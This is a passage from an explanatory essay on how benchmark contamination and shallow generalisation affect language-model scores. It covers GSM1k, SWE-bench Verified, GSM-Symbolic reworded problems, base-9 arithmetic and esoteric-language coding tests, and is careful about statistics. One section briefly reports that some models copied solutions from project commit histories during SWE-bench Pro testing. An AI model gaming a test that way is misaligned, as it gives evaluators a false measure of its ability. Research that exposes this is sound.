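Frontier developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or their models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not GSM8K was in the data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

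They also tested whether memorisation explained the gaps, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of the same Mistral model assigned the lowest and highest probabilities, yet had similar gaps. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

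A model can score higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k even if no test items leaked. Developers may collect training problems that resemble GSM8K, or save many versions of a model during training and release whichever scores best on it. The gap between the two scores reflects the combined effect of these practices and any leakage. It doesn't show the effect of dense training coverage of grade-school problems in general, which would raise both scores equally.

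### Training on the test task

Developers commonly collect training data that resembles a benchmark, and this breaks no rule. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training. For example, MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. A developer who knows its format might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data without including any from MMLU.

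This makes models hard to compare, because some have already trained on more task-related data than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore fine-tune every model on the same task-related data before testing it. Suppose an older model scores 45% and a newer one, trained with the same amount of computing power, scores 60%. If they score 63% and 64% after the same fine-tuning, nearly all of the newer model's lead came from its earlier training on task-related data. If the gap stays at 15 points, that kind of training doesn't explain it.

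On MMLU, newer models had seemed to make better use of computing power than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after the adjustment, both followed the same curve of accuracy against computing power. The adjustment also affects claims about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models had seemed unable to beat chance on MMLU, but after practice, scores began to rise at much smaller sizes. The small models evidently had some of the relevant knowledge but were unfamiliar with the task.

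Without the adjustment, a benchmark can exaggerate progress between model generations and understate the abilities of older or smaller models. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how deep any model's skill is, because every model has now been trained for the test.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

Training directly on the test questions ought to be the surest way to a high score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used this to examine the ordinary practice of splitting a benchmark into training and test questions. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another, the "oracle", on the test questions, then gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is

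OPG = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy.

These are the results of reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
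| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Having the test questions in advance gave the oracle almost no advantage. With supervised fine-tuning, however, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, the gap was 4.7% on GSM8K and more than 30% on the other three benchmarks. But that training made the model worse overall. On MATH, even the oracle fell from 68.8% to 64.2%, so the supervised gaps are a poor standard of comparison.

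Chen and colleagues conclude from the near-zero gaps that a held-out test no longer distinguishes generalisation from fitting the benchmark. But a gap of zero is ambiguous. In the addition example, the OPG on two-digit sums would be zero for both the complete lookup table and the column method, although only the column method works on longer sums.

A near-zero gap may also be due more to reinforcement learning than to the benchmark. Each pass-or-fail result carries so little information that the oracle may have been unable to memorise the test. On MATH, the model reached 73.6% after training on only a tenth of the training questions, which suggests that the training mainly brought out skills it already had.

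Chen and colleagues rule out leaked test questions as the explanation because both trained copies beat the original model. That doesn't follow, since a model can have been trained on part of a benchmark and still have room to improve on it.

To find what the averages miss, they also trained copies of the model on 2,000 problems from one narrow region of the data, then tested them on five sets of problems with increasingly different content. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, but the gain shrank as the problems became less similar, and on the least similar set it became a loss of 2.5 points. Each set had only 80 problems, so that loss amounts to two problems. The shrinking gain is clear enough, but a loss that small doesn't clearly show that narrow training does active harm.

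### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which nearly every leading developer has used, is the benchmark with the best-documented contamination. Released in 2023, it gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the project's programmers dealt with it. Hidden tests check the model's changes. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks from the benchmark that experts had reviewed for fairness. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

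OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tasks that models still failed were unfair. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which make up 16.4% of the benchmark. For example, some tests required a function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for unrequested features. A model that failed all the flawed tasks and solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%.

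The second reason is contamination, which the unfair tasks helped to expose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail from the project's release notes.

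OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of another task's description and fix from little more than the task's ID number. This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, so it is unclear how much of their scores came from recall.

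OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its tasks are longer, and the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The flaws made scores too high as well as too low, because some tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass.

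Models can also find the answers during the test, which filtering the training data cannot prevent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes the results of checks for leaks and flawed tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful because it would show how much a model's rank depends on the doubtful tasks.

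Newer coding tests use tasks written specifically for them. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, engineers wrote 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects, and 76 of these requests are kept private. Models may have been trained on the projects' code, but the requested changes have no published solutions to memorise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports scores of 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 46.5% for Claude Fable 5.1.

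The 17-point difference between Astra and Fable 5.1 is striking because Epoch AI's software scale had put Fable 5.1 slightly ahead. Contamination of older tests is one possible explanation. But Pigott's final tasks were chosen to be difficult for current models, which lowers all the scores and may have lowered some more than others.

In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, a model gets a program it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The programs are well known and their code is public, so models have probably trained on some of it. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which describes a revised version with 50 held-out tasks, argues that having read a program's code does not mean a model can reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. That is reasonable for large programs, but it relies on an assumption about how models recall code, so it is less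 secure than keeping the code out of the training data.

### What private, refreshed and post-cutoff tests rule out

Test makers can keep a test fresh by withholding its items from model developers (private tests), replacing the items regularly (refreshed tests), or using only items from after the model's training data ends (post-cutoff tests).

| Kind of test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
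|---|---|---|
| Private | Training on the items or choosing a model version by its score on them, as long as the items stay secret | Practice on similar tasks; flaws that outsiders cannot find |
| Refreshed | Long-term benefit from items that leak | Practice on the format; changes in difficulty between editions |
| Post-cutoff | Training on the items or on discussions of them | Older problems with the same solution; differences in topic and wording |

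Tests are hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, and relied on developers not to train on the questions. In case those leaked, Zhang's team held back some other problems. Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't audit private tasks the way OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's public ones. Releasing a sample, as Pigott did with 24 tasks, is a sensible compromise.

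Post-cutoff tests need no secrecy, and the strictest of them, forecasting contests, cannot leak because nobody knows the answers yet. Other post-cutoff items become ordinary public items once a newer model trains on them. They also tend to differ from older items in ways other than date. Braun cites work in which a classifier could often tell whether a text came from before or after a cutoff by its subject and style alone, without consulting the language model. A model may therefore score lower on newer items because the topics are new, rather than because it has no memorised answers to rely on. GSM1k largely avoids this problem because its writers matched the old problems so closely, but few benchmarks have a newer version matched this well.

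Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that refresh their items or draw them at random from a growing pool. Their own MuSR experiment shows that this is not always enough. The unseen half consisted of new mysteries from the same program, and the fine-tuned model scored as well on them as on the mysteries it had trained on, so a new edition every month would have given the same high score. They therefore also recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field, where the model already scores well above chance, to show whether a gain is confined to one benchmark.

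## Whether rewording a problem lowers the score

In a perturbation test, the tester changes a detail of existing problems, such as a name or the setting, and sees whether the model's score drops. This takes less work than writing new problems. Someone who can work out how many apples Sophie has left can also work out how many pencils Omar has left. A model that can solve only the first problem was probably relying on some surface feature of it, perhaps because the problem was in its training data.

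A lower score on altered problems shows that the original score overstated generalisation only if the altered problems are as hard as the originals, the answer key is correct for both, and the drop is too large to be chance. Most disputes about these tests concern whether those conditions hold.

### One problem and its variants

The phone problem below and the version with an extra condition come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind. The other variants are made up for illustration.

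| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. What does a 60-minute call cost? | $31 |
| New setting | A boatyard charges the same rates. What does a 60-minute trip cost? | $31 |
| New numbers | The booth charges $0.80 a minute for 15 minutes, then $0.60. What does a 45-minute call cost? | $30 |
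| Irrelevant clause | As in the original, but the call was 5 minutes longer than yesterday's. | $31 |
| Extra condition | As in the original, but after 25 minutes the price falls again, to $0.30. | $24 |

Changing a problem's setting leaves the calculation the same. Changing its numbers doesn't affect the method but can make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant clause also leaves the calculation the same, but the solver has to recognise that the clause is irrelevant.

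The extra condition makes the problem harder for anyone. The original takes four operations (one subtraction, two multiplications and one addition), and the version with a third price takes seven. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with each added condition, and they took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The result is weak evidence of shallow skill, because a solver who makes occasional slips will also do worse on longer problems, and one added condition can mean several more steps.

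### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They added rules to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. From each template they generated 50 variants, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, with one version of each problem in every set. They then tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

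For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of those on the 50 new sets. Changing only the names had a fairly small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, scored almost as well on the variants as on the originals, while the scores of several Gemma and Phi models (small open models from Google and Microsoft) dropped more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had trained on the original questions. They also hypothesised that models of the time were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

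GSM-Symbolic emphasises how much each model's score varied between 50 sets of problems that differed only in their names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. According to the paper, a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this.

### How much variation to expect from chance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right. The standard error of its score on n questions, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true 90%, is

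√(0.9 × 0.1 / n).

With 100 questions and a true score of 90%, the standard error is 3 points. About 95% of the time, the measured score will be within two standard errors of the true one, or between 84% and 96%. A fall from 90% to 87% on a test of this size could easily be chance.

The same calculation explains most of the variation between sets. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 100 questions is 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini both averaged around 80%, and their ranges were smaller than this. The spread is therefore evidence only that these models made mistakes, which was already clear from their average scores.

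*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts tutorial by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, uses GSM-Symbolic as a case study to explain why such evaluations need basic statistics. The difference in scores between the original questions and the variants is more interesting than the spread of scores across the variants, but it also needs a statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had only 100 original questions.

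### Testing the drops

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* with 20 of the open models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. They could not treat the 5,000 variants as separate questions, because a model that finds the phone problem hard will probably find most versions of it hard. Fifty versions therefore provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated problems would.

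They dealt with this by using a mixed model, a statistical formula that gives each question its own difficulty. For each language model, they fitted

log(odds of a right answer) = b + u + v × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original).

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an 80% chance of a right answer means odds of 4. The number b measures how well the language model does on a typical question. The number u, a random intercept, differs for each of the 100 templates and raises or lowers the odds for a template's original question and all its variants together. The number v is the effect of being a variant, and it is negative if variants are harder than their originals.

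Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 69.0% on the originals to 61.1% on the variants. Under the formula, being a variant multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.43. This would reduce an 80% chance of a correct answer (odds of 4) to 63% (odds of 1.72). The average drop was smaller because many questions were so easy or so hard for the model that a change in the odds barely changed its chance of answering correctly.

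To find out how much such an estimate depended on the particular questions, Długosz and colleagues refitted the formula 2,000 times, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. For Gemma 2 9B, 95% of the estimates were between 0.17 and 0.92. In the example, the chance of a right answer could therefore have dropped from 80% to anywhere between 40% and 79%.

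Eight of the 20 models had drops that were statistically significant by the usual 5% threshold, meaning that a difference that large would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. But 20 tests would produce about one significant result by chance alone. After a standard correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

### What a non-significant drop means

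The other models did not necessarily do equally well on both sets. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points and Mathstral 7B lost 6.9, which is practically the same, but only Mathstral's loss was significant before the correction. For the largest Gemma model, estimates of the odds of a correct answer on the variants ranged from about a seventh of the odds on the original problems to nearly double, so the experiment could not rule out a serious loss or an improvement.

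Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. If each model had been equally likely to score higher or lower, independently of the others, the chance of at least 19 drops would have been about 1 in 50,000. The models were not independent, since they all answered the same questions, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, the pattern suggests that something about the variants made them harder for these models.

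More variants of the same 100 problems would do little to show how large the effect is for each model. Templates based on more problems would help, but halving the standard error requires four times as many problems.

### Larger numbers in the variants

One reason the variants were harder is that they contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to those of the original questions and reported no significant increase overall. But Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets and found that those in the variants were clearly larger overall. The share of numbers below a certain cut-off was 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

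They then added number size to their formula, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. For example, a question containing 10 and 100 scores 1 + 2 = 3, and each extra digit adds about 1. With this adjustment, being a variant no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight models.

When Długosz and colleagues asked phi-2 to write a short Python program for each problem and let a computer run it, the model's score no longer fell. It got 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. This suggests that phi-2 could work out the right steps for the variants but made mistakes when it did the arithmetic itself.

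Długosz and colleagues argue that such mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning. That is fair, but arithmetic is still shallow if it gets noticeably worse when the numbers are slightly larger. The adjustment changes which skill looks shallow, and for phi-2 that is probably calculation more than understanding the problem.

For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the size of the numbers did not explain the drop in score, but the drop was no longer significant when the worked examples in the prompt were in a different style. Długosz and colleagues think that these two models were repeating patterns from their training data, but acknowledge that they could not fully rule out sensitivity to the prompt's format. Their experiment did not include recent or proprietary models and did not test irrelevant clauses.

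### Irrelevant clauses

Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores by far the most in the 2024 experiment. In one problem, Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He picked 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems with such clauses, accuracy fell for every model, including significantly for o1-preview and by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini.

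These drops are too large to be due to chance. But the clause about small kiwis may be more relevant than it seems. People rarely mention a detail in a short problem for no reason, so a solver might assume that the small kiwis don't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, 945 of which were usable. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. The experimenters then had GPT-5.5 sort the clauses and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the question. They dropped, for example, a clause giving an item's price last month, since a solver might reasonably wonder which price to use. On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between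 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

This makes ambiguity a good explanation for much of the original result, at least for stronger models. GPT-4o's score had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in 2024. With 117 questions, the standard error of a score near 95% is about 2 points, so a loss of 30 points would have been obvious, though a loss of 3 or 4 might not have been.

However, the sorting could have made the models look better than they are. A language model misled by a clause may also judge it ambiguous, so the sorting could remove the clauses that mislead language models. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses when it did the sorting, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed. The drops were not significant with either selection, which is reassuring, but having people sort the clauses would be a better check.

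Ambiguity also explains less about the small models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some of them eight worked examples whose correct solutions ignored a clause of this kind. The examples should have shown them how to handle such clauses, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

### New stories with the same calculation

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) started from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and had language models change the story while keeping the numbers, the calculation and the answer. For example, a problem about the spread of a plague might become one about the spread of a rumour. People checked every new version.

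They tested newer models in 14 configurations, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each run at two levels of reasoning effort. They also tested plain paraphrases and the GSM-Symbolic variants. Paraphrasing lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points, and the drop was not significant in any configuration. The GSM-Symbolic variants lowered scores by 2.4 points on average, with significant drops in seven configurations. The new stories lowered them by 2.3 points, with significant drops in eleven.

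These averages come from all the stories that passed the quality checks. The drops that Singh and colleagues emphasise are larger because they first applied a "strictness filter". Three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted each new version, and a version stayed in the test if at least one of them got it wrong. Versions that all three got right stayed only if the similarity of their wording to the original's was within a certain range, and the strictest setting removed them all.

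The average drop grew as the filter became stricter, as the table shows. Singh and colleagues also applied their method to problems that other researchers had altered, from GSM-Symbolic and from GSM-Plus, whose changes include different arithmetic and irrelevant sentences.

| Similarity range for problems that all three models solved | New stories kept | Average drop: new stories | Average drop: new stories on GSM-Symbolic | Average drop: new stories on GSM-Plus |
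|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 685 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.30–0.70 | 498 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.35–0.65 | 386 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.40–0.60 | 300 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| 0.45–0.55 | 199 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| All removed | 111 | 12.0 | 26.2 | 27.7 |

### How the filter could produce a drop

Such a filter can lower scores even if rewording has no effect. Suppose that 1,000 new versions are exactly as hard as their originals, and every model solves 800 of them. On each of the other 200, each of the three older models has an independent 50% chance of success, while a newer model has an 80% chance. The newer model's expected score on all 1,000 versions is (800 + 160) / 1,000 = 96%.

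The strictest filter removes all 800 easy versions and the 25 hard ones (one in eight) that all three older models happen to solve. This leaves 175 versions, or 17.5% of the total. The newer model scores 80% on these, 16 points lower than before, because the easy questions are gone. In the real experiment, the strictest setting kept 16% of the new stories, and the average drop grew by about 10 points.

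Comparing each new version only with its own original would reduce this bias but not remove it. Some rewritings make a problem clearer and others more confusing. Even if these effects cancel out on average, selecting for versions the older models got wrong will keep more of the confusing ones.

The filter also concentrates any faulty questions. Seven faulty questions would be about 1% of the 685 stories, but if all seven passed the strictest filter, they would be 6% of the 111 that remain. One of the published examples shows how a fault can arise. In the simpler version, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100, buys 4 packs of crackers at $0.25 each, spends the rest on pretzels at $1 each and keeps $11 in change. He therefore buys 1,088 pretzels. In the version that models often get wrong, Priya "spent $1100" on similar goods and ends up with 1% of her money as change. If she really spent $1,100,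 the answer is 1,099 and not 1,088, so a model that read the question correctly could be marked wrong.

The filtered results show that newer models get some rewritten problems wrong, which is useful to anyone looking for weaknesses, but they don't show how often rewording causes a mistake. The unfiltered averages of 2.3 to 5.0 points are better estimates of that, though even these include some faulty questions. For example, Singh and colleagues found a GSM-Symbolic problem in which the solver has to find the total value of six fish but is given the weights of only three.

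Checking the new versions also revealed a case of memorisation. An original problem mixes a grape drink with a peach drink that is four-sixths water, and the answer is 14 litres of water. A faulty rewrite made the peach drink 60% water, which changes the answer to 13.4 litres. Llama 4 Maverick wrote out the original solution, including the four-sixths fraction, then tried at length to solve the new problem and answered 14. The check on answers would have marked this as correct, so memorisation can also raise scores on altered problems if their answers stay the same.

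### The Alice in Wonderland problems

Another approach is to vary a very simple problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, tested models on variations of a family puzzle that kept the structure and difficulty the same. In one example, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the model must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

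The first version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), used four variations of a problem that differed only in their numbers, yet the share of right answers varied greatly between them. The largest versions of two models were right well over 30% of the time, while many other models got almost none right despite high scores on standard benchmarks.

Using several sets of numbers matters because a wrong method can give the right answer by luck. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, each brother has four sisters, so a model that just repeats the number of brothers will get it right. The rule "add one to the number of sisters" works for every set of numbers, so a model that had learned it should not do well on one set and badly on another.

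Nezhurina and colleagues also gave the models control problems of a similar form and ruled out trouble with reading the text or handling the numbers. The models therefore seem to have difficulty working out the family relationships, rather than doing arithmetic with larger numbers.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek's R1 did clearly better than conventional models, but their results still varied strongly between equivalent versions of the same problem. This variation is better evidence of shallow skill than the variation between GSM-Symbolic's sets, because it compares versions of one problem rather than averages over a hundred different ones. But the evidence comes from a narrow family of puzzles that contain a trap, and the reasoning models were early ones. It shows that a model can score well on benchmarks and still fail at something this simple, but not how common such failures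 are.

### How newer models respond to different changes

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) compared several kinds of changes to the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic used. A language model generated altered versions at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth, leaving 4,473. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, weighted so that larger changes to the text count more.

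| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling mistakes and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer background text | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

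Rewording lowered each model's score by between 1.5 and 3.8 points. Golsefid defines collapse as accuracy at some level of severity falling below 80% of the model's score on the unaltered problems. No model collapsed at any severity of rewording. The 80% threshold is generous, since o4-mini could have dropped from 98% to 79% without collapsing, but the averages in the table show that its loss was small.

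Adding irrelevant sentences made only GPT-4o-mini's score collapse. The scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, which agrees with the finding that stronger models can ignore clearly irrelevant clauses. Phi-4-mini's score fell less than GPT-4o-mini's with irrelevant sentences, but much more with spelling mistakes.

All four models' scores collapsed when the text contained instructions that conflicted with the task, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. This reflects which instructions a model follows more than its mathematical ability. The models also struggled with questions based on an impossible premise, where the right response was to point out the problem. The three commercial models did so only 7–8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. The request for a numerical answer may have encouraged this, but it can't fully explain it, because the same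 models pointed out missing information more than 90% of the time.

The newest models in these studies were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost 0.1 points on paraphrased problems, 1.3 on GSM-Symbolic and 1.4 on the unfiltered new stories, none of which was significant. At the same setting, GPT-5.1 lost 2.3, 5.2 and 2.8 points, and the drops on GSM-Symbolic and the new stories were significant, so a newer version is not always less sensitive to such changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most 2 points when the added clauses were clearly irrelevant. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

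Rewording grade-school mathematics problems lowers the scores of strong recent models by at most a few points on average. This is only weak evidence against the view that scores reflect what training covered. These models were trained on a vast number of grade-school problems, so even an unusual version may be close to something in their training data. The problems are also easy enough that a strong model rarely gets any version wrong. For o1-preview, the gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder tasks, so a more demanding test would reword problems that the leading models still often get wrong.

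## Whether the model has learned a general procedure

A reworded problem still needs the same calculation, so a model can pass a perturbation test with a method that works only on the usual kind of problem. A general procedure is a method that gives the right answer in every case of a task, including cases unlike those in training. Researchers look for one by changing the rules of a familiar task, making problems longer than those in training, and examining what the model computes internally.

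### Addition in base 9

School addition is a general procedure, and it works in any number base B. Going from right to left, add the two digits in a column and any carry to get a sum s. Then

digit to write = the remainder when dividing s by B

carry = (s − digit) / B.

In the sum 47 + 36, the right-hand column adds up to thirteen. In base 10, that is 3 with 1 to carry, so the answer is 83. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four units, so the column gives 4 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 84. Someone who knows the procedure only has to change the base, whereas a lookup table of base-10 sums is no help.

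In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit sums in each of five bases and told it to work step by step. They also checked that it understood each base by asking which number follows a given one (in base 9, 20 follows 18).

| Base | Sums correct | Next number correct | Sums correct after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
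| 9 | 38.6% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 100% | 88.7% |

Misunderstanding the base can't explain GPT-4's score of 39% in base 9. If the model had misread the base in a tenth of the sums and otherwise added as well as in base 10, it would have scored about 88%.

Some bases may be harder than others. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer. But GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern with common and rare ciphers.

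The size of the improvement after 16 worked examples seems at least as important as the remaining gap, which Wu and colleagues emphasise. Base 9 has 81 pairs of digits, and 16 two-digit sums show at most 32 of them, so GPT-4 can't have reached 88% by copying columns from the examples. It evidently had most of a general method but seldom used it without examples.

In their chess test, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether four-move openings were legal. GPT-4 always knew where the swapped pieces started, so its errors are harder to attribute to misunderstanding the setup. Its accuracy still fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, when guessing would get 50%. Across eleven tasks, the models usually did worse under the changed rules but better than chance. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the new ones, and Wu and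 colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist.

Later reasoning models handle some changes of this kind easily. *Executable Counterfactuals*, a 2025 study of reasoning about code, found that o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do if one of its values changed. They got less than half right when they first had to infer a hidden value from what the program had already done. This inference adds a step, so the lower score may reflect the task's greater difficulty as well as its unfamiliarity.

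### The same programs in obscure languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, changed the programming language instead. They wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which have almost no practical use. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells or change a cell's value by one. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda builds everything by combining functions, and Shakespeare programs read like a play.

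Each of these languages can express any computation that Python can. The models received the language's documentation, and a program had to pass all six hidden tests. For each language, this table shows the best score of any model with any prompting method and the number of GitHub projects tagged with that language.

| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
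| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The 11.2% score represents nine problems out of 80, all from the easiest quarter. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved them by running its programs and revising them up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages. Showing the models three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, whereas examples had helped GPT-4 a great deal in base 9.

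Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to two causes: the languages are rare in training data, and their inventors made them hard to use. The table suggests that the second cause matters a lot. Brainfuck has over twenty times as many tagged projects as Befunge-98 but a lower score, and Whitespace also has more projects than Befunge-98 but a score of zero. Brainfuck has no command for reading a number, so even adding two numbers means turning typed digits into quantities and back again. This makes the same problem much harder to program than in Python.

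The errors also differed between languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts failed before the program could start, so these failures give little evidence about whether it could carry an algorithm over. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid, but many gave the wrong output. GPT-5.4 had typically recognised the right kind of algorithm but made mistakes in translating it, such as moving one memory cell too far.

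These models' programming skill therefore seems shallow with respect to a change of language this large. Sharma and Chopra did not test people, who might also do badly with only a manual and five attempts. The models also could not write a translator from an ordinary language, as many programmers would. The newest model tested dates from March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen rapidly, so near-zero scores from the spring are a poor guide to what December's models can do.

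### Languages that nobody has written

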